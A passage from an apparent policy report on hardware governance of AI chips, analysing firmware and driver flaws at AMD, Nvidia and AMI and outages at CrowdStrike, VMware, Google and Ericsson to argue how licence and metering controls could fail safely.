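AMD also changed the format of its signatures, and machines with an old BIOS cannot verify the new format. On some of them, trying to load newer microcode could cause a serious processor error or leave the machine with an older version than before. AMD let these machines load a final compatible release from October 2025, but they need a new BIOS to load anything later. In April 2026, 18 months after Google's report, Ubuntu's newest version could handle the change, and its developers were still working on support for earlier versions.

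Replacing a regulator's licence-signing key could divide AI chips in the same way, but the consequences of missing the update would be worse. Those chips would stop working when their last licence ran out, whereas an unpatched AMD server can keep running on old microcode.

Attestation was useful in the AMD repair because it lets a customer's virtual machine check whether the server has the fix for the cloud-protection flaw.

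### Nvidia's firmware, licence server and usage monitor

OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0141* (2025) describes a flaw that let a customer with access to a GPU on one of Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper boards put it into a bad state and deny service. Nvidia rated the harm to availability as high and the harm to confidentiality and integrity as none, the reverse of AMD's ratings. The overall score was only 6.8, partly because the attacker needed high privileges. Hopper GPUs had been on sale since 2022, so the flaw could have existed for more than two years before it was published in early 2025.

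The UAE Cyber Security Council describes another flaw on the same boards, which Nvidia fixed in the same updates. Someone with administrator access to a server's BMC could use the flaw to become an administrator of the separate controller that manages the GPU board. A flaw like AMI's could therefore have led to control of the GPUs as well.

Nvidia later disclosed a flaw in the same type of controller on its newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes it in almost the same words as the earlier flaw. The similar wording doesn't prove that the newer systems have the same mistake, but that would be unsurprising if Nvidia had reused the code.

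Other flaws involved debugging functions, which engineers need during development but attackers can misuse later. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-23301* records a firmware misconfiguration on Nvidia's data-center systems that could allow unsafe debugging access and denial of service. Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) puts a flaw in a B300 microcontroller in a similar category but rates it low severity. A flaw in DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer, could let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip, and the UAE Cyber Security Council lists it as critical.

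Nvidia's Delegated License Service lets an organisation issue licences for Nvidia software from a server on its own network. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) warned in October of several flaws in it. The worst, which scored 8.7, could let an attacker without a login read sensitive information and execute commands. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24241* (2026) records a further authentication fault, which could only leak information. The service licenses software, not the GPU itself, but a regulator's licence server would have to do much the same job.

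Nvidia's DCGM Exporter is the closest thing to a meter. It reads each GPU's utilisation, memory use, power consumption and errors, and publishes them for other systems to collect. Researchers at the company Lava found that anyone who could reach the program over a network might be able to crash it. The attack could also slow other work on the server, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

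Between March and May 2026, Lava found more than 2,000 servers, with over 12,000 GPUs, that exposed the program to the internet without a password. About a quarter of these servers also exposed the debugging functions behind the flaw. The researchers first blamed the operators' settings, but then reproduced the behaviour with Nvidia's unmodified official version. Nvidia published a security bulletin in July.

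### Why firmware faults last

Most firmware passes through several companies before it reaches a data center. AMI, for example, sends fixes to server makers, which must build them into their own updates and notify customers. Eclypsium counted over a dozen affected manufacturers. Companies in the middle may know little about the firmware they pass on. Red Hat, a software company, writes in *CVE-2024-56161*, its notice on the AMD flaw, that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over other vendors' firmware.

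A driver fix can reach a computer maker's customers weeks after the flaw is published. GCVE (2026) dates the publication of one Nvidia driver flaw to 28 January 2026. According to Dell's *DSA-2026-015* (2026), the corrected driver for one of its Alienware consumer laptops was released on 12 March, 43 days later. Server owners may get fixes sooner, but they can have trouble finding out who is responsible for providing them. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for Dell GPU servers at a financial company asked whether machines with no outside connection needed a patch. Dell's support staff had referred the writer to Nvidia, but the writer had no Nvidia support contract.

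After a fix is released, the operator still has to install it. Eclypsium notes that patching the AMI flaw requires downtime, and AMD's fix involved a BIOS update and a reboot. An operator in the middle of a long training run therefore has a reason to delay installation.

CNAS's proposed security module would refuse to run outdated firmware, so owners could not put off updates. This would improve security if fixes always arrived on time. But according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, CISA gave federal agencies three weeks after listing the AMI flaw, until 16 July, to act. That is about half as long as the delay on the Alienware laptop and less than a quarter of the gap between AMD's March bulletin and MiTAC's advisory. If a chip enforced a deadline that short, it could stop working for lawful owners whose suppliers had not yet sent them the fix. A fairer deadline would start when the fix became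 available for the owner's machine.

### Rising counts and AI-assisted discovery

Nvidia's May 2026 update to its GPU display drivers fixed 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. On 30 September, Nvidia disclosed 98 driver flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) says that 63 of them were high-severity. Some were in firmware or in the driver's privileged code. A longer gap between bulletins probably doesn't explain the rise, since the previous ones came out in October, January and May, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026).

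Vulnerability counts depend on how hard people have looked as well as how many flaws there are, so the sevenfold rise in Nvidia's count over the summer is unlikely to mean that its drivers became seven times worse. Intel's 2017 list came from a review that Intel began only after outsiders had found problems. A heavily examined driver can have a long list of known flaws while a new licensing module has none, just because nobody has examined the module yet.

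AI systems may account for part of the September figure, since by 2026 they had become much better at finding software flaws. But Security NEXT does not credit them with finding any of Nvidia's flaws, and human research teams discovered the AMD, AMI and Infineon flaws before 2026. The effect of AI on firmware security is therefore mostly inferred.

AI would probably make the hardest step for attackers, finding a flaw, easier. Eclypsium said that writing an exploit for the AMI flaw was not difficult once the flaw was found, and that AMI's firmware was unencrypted and so open to inspection. An AI system that can search compiled firmware could do much of the work of finding such flaws. It could also compare a patched version with the old one to identify what the manufacturer had fixed, while many machines were still waiting for the update.

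Manufacturers can run the same searches, with the advantage of having the source code. The searches would help them most before release, especially before they commit code to read-only memory. After release, a discovery protects customers only once the fix reaches their machines, but an attacker can use it immediately. Faster discovery might therefore favour attackers where firmware takes months to patch, even if it favours defenders where software updates overnight. It would also lead to more updates, and if chips were required to run current firmware, each update would force downtime.

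### The dispute over reused components

Supporters of a governance stack can argue that it would add few new vulnerabilities because designers could build much of it from components that already ship. Every server with a BMC is exposed to BMC flaws, whether or not anyone licenses its GPUs. Shipped components have also had years of outside testing, which new ones written for a regulator would start without.

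The opposing argument is that the amount of new code matters less than what the existing code would be able to do. If a regulator made a chip's permission to run depend on an existing component, bugs already in that component could stop the chip. Readers can use the cases above to compare the two arguments, although the right-hand column of this table is a judgement about designs nobody has built.

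| Flaw | What an attacker gains today | What might change if the component could stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon's key generation | A private key | The regulator rejects all the weak keys, and lawful chips cannot renew their licences |
| Intel's management engine | Hidden code, false attestation or a crash | False attestation leads the regulator to distrust all the affected processors |
| AMI's server controller | Full control, including the power to disable the server | Very little |
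| AMD's microcode check | Unsigned microcode, for an administrator | Owners evade the rules, and the regulator may stop trusting the affected processors |
| Nvidia's Hopper firmware | A GPU in a bad state | The chip mistakes the bad state for tampering and stays locked |
| Nvidia's licence server | Commands run on the server | The attacker withholds permission from every chip that depends on it |
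| Nvidia's usage monitor | A crashed monitor, and perhaps a slower server | A fail-closed chip stops because nobody can read its usage |

The AMI case supports the first argument, because an attacker who can already brick a server gains nothing from being able to block its licence. Backup sites do not necessarily help today either. Eclypsium's *BMC&C Lights Out Forever* warned in 2023 that a provider's fallback data centers in other regions might have the same AMI flaws.

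Most of the other cases support the second argument. Several flaws that now only expose a secret or crash a monitor would become ways to stop chips. Recovery would also be harder, because an operator can now restart a crashed monitor without permission but might need a regulator's approval to restart a chip that had locked itself.

A stranger could use some of the recorded flaws against a lawful owner. Exploiting the worst flaws in the AMI controller, the licence server and the usage monitor required only a network connection to the component, with no login. The attacks on AMD's microcode and Nvidia's board controller required administrator rights, so they are more worrying for a regulator trying to constrain owners than for an owner trying to keep chips running.

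On balance, the ability to reuse existing components is a good argument for a stack that only reports. Chips already ship with attestation, and its flaws do limited damage to availability as long as no chip stops when a report fails. The argument is much weaker for a stack that can halt chips, because existing bugs could then trigger a halt. Such a stack would also need a tamper-resistant meter and an on-chip licence check, neither of which exists yet.

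Nobody has compared similar chips with and without governance code, so how many flaws the code would add is unknown. A manufacturer could measure part of the effect by giving outside researchers two firmware versions for the same chip, one with the licence check and one without, and equal time to examine each. The test would miss flaws that take years to find, like the one in AMD's signature check.

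## Case report: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A flaw in privileged code can stop machines without an attack. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file that crashed millions of Windows computers, including some at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike and Microsoft both published technical accounts, so outsiders can trace the causes in unusual detail. Like a governance stack, CrowdStrike's software ran with high privileges on many organisations' machines and took frequent updates from a single supplier, though it had nothing to do with AI chips.

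### What the sensor does in the Windows kernel

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks and block harmful software. Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows notifies this driver when programs do certain things, such as create a file or open a named pipe (a channel for passing data between programs). The driver then compares the activity with patterns that CrowdStrike supplies.

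Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies run code in the kernel. Kernel code can observe the whole system, including malware that starts before ordinary programs, and it can sometimes process heavy traffic faster. It is also hard to disable, even for an attacker with administrator rights. Governance code would need this resistance to being disabled even more, because the administrator may be the person it has to constrain.

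However, kernel code cannot restart after a failure as an ordinary program can, so a serious error crashes the whole machine. Microsoft therefore recommends keeping only a minimal sensor in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions. Ordinary programs can manage updates and read content files, but CrowdStrike's kernel driver read the content files itself.

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It tested new sensor code automatically and manually, then released it in stages to its own computers, early adopters and finally all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent detection patterns separately, in data files that it could release quickly when it learned of a new threat. An automated validator checked these files, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, and customers' version settings did not apply to them.

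CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) correctly states that this content "is not code or a kernel driver", but kernel code read the content and acted on it, so a bad file could crash a computer just as bad code could.

### A field that no test had used

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of its sensor, which could look for attacks that misuse named pipes. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a mismatch in this version. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for the new type of pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

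The mismatch did no harm as long as no pattern needed the 21st field. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard there, meaning that any value would match. So did the four patterns that it released in March and April. On 19 July it released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The outage then followed in five steps:

1. The validator compared the patterns with the definitions file, which listed 21 fields, and passed them.
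2. CrowdStrike relied on its March stress test, the validator and the earlier successful releases, and did not test the new patterns in the sensor itself.
3. The file went out to online Windows computers with version 7.11 or later, with no trial on a small group first.
4. At the next named-pipe notification, the driver looked for a 21st value in a list of 20. It did not check the length of the list, so it read beyond the end and treated what it found there as a memory address.
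5. The address was invalid, the sensor could not handle the error, and Windows crashed.

Microsoft examined crash reports and confirmed that the driver had read beyond its permitted memory.

The case partly supports the complexity argument. The missing length check was an ordinary programming mistake, like Heartbleed. The mismatch is a better example of an interaction, because the validator and the sensor were each internally consistent but used different numbers of fields. The crash required both the missing check and the mismatch, so correcting either would have prevented it.

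Outside certification did not catch the problem either. CrowdStrike puts each new Windows sensor through Microsoft's driver certification, using the content files that are current at the time. The July file did not exist when version 7.11 was tested. A regulator's certificate for a chip's licensing firmware likewise could not cover data files written later.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

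CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to recover.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | Version 7.11 of the sensor becomes generally available |
| 5 March | CrowdStrike stress-tests the new pattern type and releases the first pattern |
| 8 to 24 April | CrowdStrike releases three more patterns without trouble |
| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
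| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 24 July, 5 p.m. Pacific time | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
| 29 July, 5 p.m. Pacific time | About 99% are online |

Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were not affected. The others had saved the file to disk. When a crashed computer restarted, the driver loaded early, read the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike could offer a corrected file, but a computer had to stay running long enough to download it. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million systems entered reboot loops.

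According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*, someone had to start each affected computer in safe mode, which loads only a basic set of drivers, and delete the faulty file. Microsoft published scripts to help with this and worked with CrowdStrike to develop a faster method for machines in its Azure cloud. Delta Air Lines still had to reset 40,000 servers manually, according to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*.

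The recovery percentages come from CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The 97% figure compares the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update, so it includes sensors that never crashed. ITPro treats it as the share of affected computers that were working again. If half of the sensors had crashed, for example, a 3% shortfall would mean that 6% of the crashed machines were still offline. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 99% figure is consistent with either a full recovery or a small number of computers still being down. ITPro reports that some companies took weeks to recover fully.

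### Estimates of the damage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft did not explain how it reached this figure, but it was not a simple count of crash reports. Microsoft later noted that it had reports from only some of the affected devices, because it samples reports and customers choose whether to send them.

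The outage affected a small share of computers but caused so much disruption because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. A fault in a leading AI chip manufacturer's governance firmware could affect a much larger share, since it could reach nearly all the chips the manufacturer had sold with that firmware.

Estimates of the cost are less reliable than the technical findings. ITPro puts the cost to affected companies at $5.4 billion but does not say who made the estimate or how. Delta, which is suing CrowdStrike for damages, estimates its loss at more than $500 million, including lost revenue and compensation to customers. *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (Newsmax, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's share price fell 32% in 11 days, which removed $25 billion of market value. That fall reflects investors' expectations for CrowdStrike and does not measure the harm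 to customers.

CrowdStrike's accounts are more precise but cover only its own costs. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* records incident-related expenses of $60 million in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, $118 million in the following year, and $18 million in the next quarter, for a total of about $196 million after insurance.

The outage led Delta to cancel an estimated 7,000 flights in five days and United about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). ITPro puts Delta's figure at 5,000. CrowdStrike and Microsoft claim that Delta turned down their offers of help, though both have an interest in blaming Delta. The comparison suggests that the damage from such an outage depends heavily on how quickly the owner can recover, but the airlines may also have differed in how many of their essential computers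 ran Falcon.

Insurance covered some of the losses. United Airlines says seven insurers paid its claim, and it is suing an eighth for $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

### What had changed by 2026

To correct the fault, CrowdStrike added the missing length check on 25 July 2024, and two days later it began using a build tool that compares the two field counts. It also began to test every new pattern before release. Each pattern now goes first to a small trial group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each step to check for crashes. Customers can choose where and when to install content updates. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

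Microsoft tried to change how security companies release updates. It discussed safer deployment with other security companies at a meeting in September 2024, described in *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). Microsoft later announced in *Windows security* that all updates to security products must be released in stages and monitored.

Moving security products out of the kernel is slower. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that selected partners would receive a private preview of new Windows functions in July 2025. These functions let security products run as ordinary programs. The work was still at the preview stage late that year, and it is unclear how far products had moved by 2026. CrowdStrike wrote in 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could work without any kernel driver.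 Its chief technology innovation officer has since praised the project, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft wants to avoid another disastrous global outage*. heise online's *Microsoft wants to make Windows drivers more secure* reports that Microsoft now plans a similar effort for other types of driver.

Microsoft also released a tool called Quick Machine Recovery in August 2025. It lets a computer that cannot start normally connect to the internet from a separate recovery system and download a repair.

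Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, and the case remains unresolved. Delta's claims include breach of contract, gross negligence and computer trespass. In May 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims and let the others proceed. CrowdStrike wrote in its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 that the parties were still in discovery, exchanging evidence. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in June that CrowdStrike had also sued Delta and that both suits were pending.

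A federal judge dismissed the shareholders' suit in January 2026, and they did not appeal. The same judge had dismissed a suit by airline passengers in 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision on 20 May 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*, the passengers lost because a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims. That ruling has little relevance to AI chips, but Delta's case is more relevant because it concerns what a supplier owes customers whose machines its update has crashed.

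### How well the comparison fits

CrowdStrike's software and hardware governance are most alike in that both rely on privileged code shared by many machines. An AI cluster might be even more exposed than CrowdStrike's customers were. The faulty file did not affect Mac or Linux computers, so an organisation with a mix of systems kept some of them running. A cluster of identical chips and firmware would not have that protection.

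The case also shows that a data file can be as dangerous as code. Suppose a regulator adds an optional location field to its chip licences, and every test licence leaves the field blank. The first licence with a real location could then crash the firmware that reads it. In Petrie's firmware design, the chip keeps its stored licences through a restart, so it could crash every time it tried to read the faulty one. As in the BootHole case, a valid signature would not protect against the error.

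Recovery might be easier in a data center than in an airport, because administrators can repair servers remotely through their management controllers. Remote repair would not help if the faulty licence were in the chip's own memory and only a working chip could erase it. A cluster of 100,000 chips, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers. If a technician needed 15 minutes per server, a team of 50 would need about 63 working hours.

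The comparison is weaker for small, simple governance code. Falcon's sensor interprets flexible patterns that CrowdStrike's staff write to describe new kinds of attack, whereas a licence could have a fixed length and a few fields. But even a very short program can omit a length check. The comparison is also weaker for code that rarely changes, such as a boot program in permanent memory, because each update can introduce an error.

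The CrowdStrike case shows that limiting a mechanism to reporting is not enough to prevent it from stopping a chip. The July patterns were meant to gather information about possible new attack techniques, and the crash happened while the driver was processing that information, not because it blocked a program. A reporting mechanism is safe in this respect only if its own failure cannot bring down the rest of the chip, for example because it runs on a separate processor that the chip can work without.

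Even if the governance code were small and stable, the data it depends on would keep changing. The damage a bad update could do would depend largely on where the machines read it.

| Data | Where it is read | Likely time of updates | Would withdrawing a bad version be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence files | On the chip | Every renewal | No, if the chip crashes whenever it reads its stored copy |
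| List of chips entitled to a licence | On the regulator's server | Every sale or transfer | Yes, if the regulator corrects it before licences run out |
| Reference values for attestation | On the verifier's server | Every firmware release | Yes, unless a failed check has locked the chip |

These answers are judgements about designs that nobody has built. Licence files seem to be the closest equivalent to CrowdStrike's content files. Errors in the other two would be easier to reverse because the data stays on a server.

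Licences also have an advantage over CrowdStrike's files because chips do not all need them at once. Shorter licences give a regulator tighter control, but a mistake in issuing them reaches more chips in the same time. In the earlier example of 30-day licences, where chips renew every 23 days at evenly spread times, an issuer that sent out faulty licences for 78 minutes would reach only about 0.24% of chips. In Petrie's off-switch design, where each security block needs two licences a day, the same mistake would reach about 11%.

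### Requirements for governance code

Each fault in the CrowdStrike case suggests a specific requirement for a governance stack.

| What went wrong | Requirement | Likely effect in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The definitions file and the code had different field counts | Compare the two automatically whenever engineers build the firmware | No crash |
| Tests had only wildcards in the 21st field | Test every field with specific values | No crash |
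| CrowdStrike relied on the validator | Load every new data file on real hardware before release | No crash |
| The driver did not check the length of the list | Reject a malformed file and keep the last good one | No crash |
| The file went to all customers without a trial | Release data files in stages, as well as code | Far fewer crashes |
| Computers reloaded the file at every restart | After repeated crashes, start without the newest data | Faster recovery |

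Staged rollout is the most valuable general safeguard because it limits the damage from mistakes that nobody anticipated. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of its customers' computers and waited a few hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, assuming the first group was typical.

When an antivirus company releases an update in stages, the last customers to receive it wait longer for protection against new attacks. A regulator could usually wait much longer between stages, because a change to a licence format is rarely urgent. Replacing a stolen signing key would be an exception. But even stages of a few hours can catch a severe fault, since CrowdStrike identified and withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes.

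A staged release catches only the faults that the first machines trigger. Version 7.11 of the sensor, which contained the mismatch, had gone through the usual staged release, but the mismatch then went unnoticed for 142 days because no pattern used the 21st field. For AI chips, the first group should therefore include every chip model and every type of licence, and should run for at least one full renewal cycle, which would be 23 days in the example with 30-day licences.

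Some of CrowdStrike's remedies would conflict with the purpose of a governance stack. Customers can now delay content updates, but a regulator could not let owners delay a new licensing rule forever. It could give them a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to update one data center before the others.

Safe mode is harder to copy. It helped Windows users by letting them start the computer without the faulty driver, but an equivalent mode on a chip would let its owner escape the licence check. One compromise would be to let a chip that keeps crashing run for a few days on its previous licence. Some owners might cause crashes deliberately to gain time, but the regulator could limit how often each chip received this extension.

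Designers could also follow Microsoft's advice to keep complicated work out of the privileged code. Ordinary software on the server could download and sort licences, then pass the chip a short message in a fixed format. The chip would still have to check the message's signature and contents, but it would have much less to interpret.

### How often such failures happen

The outage shows that an experienced company with several layers of testing can crash millions of machines with one data file. A single case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and Microsoft described incidents of this size as infrequent without giving a rate.

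CrowdStrike was founded in 2011. If July 2024 was its only outage of this kind in its first 13 years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about once in 500 years to once in just over two years. Even this very wide range assumes that researchers chose CrowdStrike in advance, when in fact they study it because of the outage. Security companies that never had one attract no such attention.

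A similar failure occurred in November 2025, when a configuration file at Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, grew larger than expected and caused crashes across its network, as Computer Weekly notes. Researchers can't calculate a failure rate from these two cases, because nobody knows how many similar updates went out safely. To estimate the risk for governance code, they would need to know how many data updates suppliers send to privileged software each year and how many of these crash machines, including the faults that suppliers catch early and never publicise.

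## Case reports: outages caused by licence, quota, certificate and firmware controls

CrowdStrike's software resembles a governance stack in its privileges, but less so in its purpose, which was to detect attacks. Other outages began in controls closer in purpose to licensing, metering, attestation and secure firmware. Between 2008 and 2026, faults in such controls stopped virtual machines from starting, locked people out of Google's services and cut off mobile phones in several countries.

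### Licence checks at VMware and Nvidia

VMware makes hypervisors, programs that let one physical server act as several separate computers, called virtual machines. At the end of July 2008 it released Update 2 for its ESX 3.5 and ESXi 3.5 hypervisors. The update contained a time limit that VMware had meant to turn off. When a server's clock reached midnight on 12 August, the software treated its own licence as expired, according to a letter from chief executive Paul Maritz quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *VMware's Updates Cause Problems, CEO Apologizes* (2008).

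The check then failed closed, so customers could no longer start virtual machines, wake suspended ones, or use VMotion to move running ones to another server. Virtual machines already running continued normally, according to repair instructions in eWeek's *VMware ESX Update Causing Disruptions* (2008).

Running a check only at start-up would protect an AI cluster from faults in that check much less than it might seem, because large training jobs restart often. Meta's Llama 3 training job had an unexpected interruption about every three hours. If interruptions occur at a constant rate, such a job has a 62% chance of at least one in any three hours and a more than 99% chance in 18 hours. If each restart required a new licence check, an 18-hour fault in the check would almost certainly stop the job.

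VMware's first remedy was to set the server's clock back to a date before 12 August. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) warned that this could break databases, mail servers and other programs in virtual machines that synchronised their clocks with the server's. Owners of governed chips would probably not have even this option, because a licence clock has to be tamper-resistant.

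Some customers asked whether VMware could quickly issue a patch that opened a licensing backdoor. VMware replied that its code had none. A backdoor would have shortened the outage, but anyone who learned of it could have used the software without paying. A regulator would face the same choice, because a backdoor that shortened outages could also let smugglers bypass the hardware controls.

VMware aimed to release an emergency patch by 6 p.m. Pacific time on 12 August. If it met that target, a server set to local time in California had the fault for 18 hours and one in Sydney for 35. The fault also made repair awkward, because operators commonly use VMotion to empty a server before working on it. VMware blamed a gap in its testing. Running the release with the clock set two or three weeks ahead would have exposed the fault.

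Nvidia's virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU, uses a milder form of licence enforcement. A virtual machine that cannot get a licence runs at full performance for a short initial period, and the software then throttles it through its driver, without locking the chip. The initial period would cover a brief outage of the licence server, but not one as long as VMware's.

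### Google's misread meter in December 2020

On 14 December 2020, Google's quota software cut off the company's User ID Service, which was working normally. The service holds a unique identifier for every Google account and handles the credentials that keep people logged in. It stores its data in a distributed database in which one machine, the leader, coordinates all changes. A separate system sets a storage quota for each Google service.

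SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) quotes Google's incident report, which traces the failure through five steps:

1. In October, Google registered the User ID Service with a new quota system but left parts of the old one in place. These parts wrongly reported that the service was using no storage.
2. A grace period delayed enforcement, so nothing happened for at least six weeks.
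3. The grace period ended, and the quota system automatically reduced the service's quota.
4. The database's leader could no longer write new data.
5. Most of the data that the service read was soon out of date. As a security precaution, the service rejects requests when it detects outdated data, so people could not log in.

Google had safeguards against unintended quota changes, but none covered the case of a single service reporting zero use. The quota system set future allowances by past use, so a reading that was too low blocked legitimate use, a failure that designers of usage limits tend to associate with readings that are too high. A regulator that based the size of each licence on the previous month's consumption could make the same mistake.

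Two checks failed closed during the outage. The quota managed storage, so suspending it for an hour did Google very little harm. The check for outdated data protected accounts, and overriding it might have let in someone whose access Google had just withdrawn. Google's engineers turned off the quota and left the check for outdated data in place.

GitLab, a software company that relied on Google's cloud, included Google's timeline in its incident record, *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020). The quota fell at 11:43 UTC, and Google's engineers found the cause 25 minutes later. They turned off quota enforcement in one data center at 12:22 and everywhere else five minutes later. Error rates were normal by 12:33. The outage lasted 47 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*.

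Google recovered quickly partly because it ran both the meter and the service that the meter controlled. On a governed chip, the meter and the service would belong to different organisations. A chip owner who found the meter was wrong would have to persuade the regulator or manufacturer to suspend it, either of which might suspect the owner of trying to evade the rules.

The grace period postponed the outage but did not prevent it, because nobody noticed the false reading during that time. If the quota system had warned engineers in October of the coming cut, they would have had weeks to correct the error. A chip could give a similar warning by reporting every check it would have failed if enforcement had been on.

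The harm varied widely between customers. The outage affected about 15% of requests to Google's cloud storage, but GitLab thought its own share was much higher because nearly all its requests needed authentication. GitLab's engineers could not report the problem through Google's ticket system, which also required a login. According to IT World Canada, the outage also affected some of the internal tools that Google's technicians used for troubleshooting.

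Most metering errors are probably smaller. On 1 October 2024, incorrect usage data caused some OpenAI customers to reach their usage limits when they should not have, according to the company's *Erroneous usage data for some API users* (2024). OpenAI corrected the error the same day.

### Blank fields in June 2025

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 came from Service Control, a program that checks whether each request from a customer's software to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. Each region has its own copy and its own database of policies, which should keep a fault in one region from affecting the others.

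Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces the full incident report. On 29 May Google added a quota check to Service Control and released it one region at a time. The new code ran only if a certain kind of policy existed, and none did, so the gradual release never tested it. Two weeks later somebody added such a policy with some blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

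CrowdStrike's outage had begun in much the same way, with dormant code and a data file sent everywhere at once. Google's was easier to repair because Google had built an off switch for the new check, so its engineers didn't need to visit any machines. They found the cause within 10 minutes, had the switch ready after about 25 and had applied it everywhere after 40.

Google (2025) reported that servers and data streams that customers had already started kept working. New requests failed because Service Control could not approve them. Most regions recovered within two hours, but the large region in Iowa took up to two hours and 40 minutes. As the copies of Service Control there restarted, they all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. Engineers had to slow down the restarts and send some traffic to other databases.

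Google said that Service Control lacked randomized exponential backoff, a standard way to prevent such a rush. With backoff, each machine waits a random time after a failed request before retrying, and the range of possible waits doubles with each further failure. For example, the 12,500 servers of a 100,000-chip cluster might restart together and request licences from an issuer that can handle 50 requests a second. If every server retried once a second, the issuer would receive up to 12,500 requests a second. If the range of waits started at one second and doubled eight times, the servers would spread their next requests over 256 seconds, or about 49 a second, which the issuer could handle.

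Estimates of the outage's length depend on what counts as recovery. Google said the main disruption lasted three hours. Its status page for office products such as Gmail shows about five hours, because one product took longer to recover. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), which reproduces Google's status feed, shows that Google closed the incident after seven hours and 27 minutes. Google took about an hour to publish its first notice because the outage had also disabled the status page. Some customers could not tell what was wrong because their own monitoring ran on Google's cloud and failed too.

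Google promised to copy policy data between regions gradually and to redesign Service Control to fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks. Failing open is an easy choice for a commercial quota, since the worst result is that some customers exceed their limits for a few hours.

It may be reasonable for chip licences too, because three extra hours of computing is about 0.03% of a year and would hardly help a smuggler. The regulator would have to limit how long and how often a chip could run this way, as with an extension for chips that keep crashing.

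A control on AI models caused a smaller outage in February 2026. Google (2026) reported that a faulty configuration change disrupted the safety filter that all its Gemini models share. Only certain requests triggered the fault, but they reduced the filter's capacity, so customers using any Gemini model through Google's Vertex AI cloud service could receive errors. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the earlier configuration and added capacity. The disruption lasted an hour and 58 minutes.

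### Expired certificates at Ericsson and Microsoft

A digital certificate identifies the owner of a cryptographic key and expires on a set date. On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's software disrupted mobile networks in several countries. The fault affected two versions of the software for the SGSN–MME, a device that tracks phones and controls their connections to the network. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) named the certificate as the main cause but described this as an initial finding.

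The best-documented effects were in Japan. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that all the company's Ericsson packet switches, in both Tokyo and Osaka, failed at 1:39 p.m. The software had been in use for nine months, and Ericsson told SoftBank that the same software had failed at the same time at carriers in 11 countries. According to an account published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the outage affected about 30.6 million lines.

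SoftBank's eastern and western centers were meant to back each other up, which would have helped if a fire or broken cable had disabled one of them. But both ran the same software with the same expiry date. The older 3G network should also have served as a fallback, but so many phones switched to it at once that it became congested and hard to use.

Engineers spent more than half of the outage finding the cause. The transmission network between the centers and the base stations was producing large numbers of alarms, and they began to disconnect some of its equipment at 2:45 p.m. They finished by 3:04, but this brought no improvement. They identified the switches as the likely source at 3:54 and began replacing the software at 4:22. Western Japan recovered at 5:35 and the rest of the country at 6:04, four hours and 25 minutes after the failure. Britain's O2 expected full restoration of its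 network to take until the next morning, according to IT-Online's *Ericsson working to restore O2 services in the UK* (2018).

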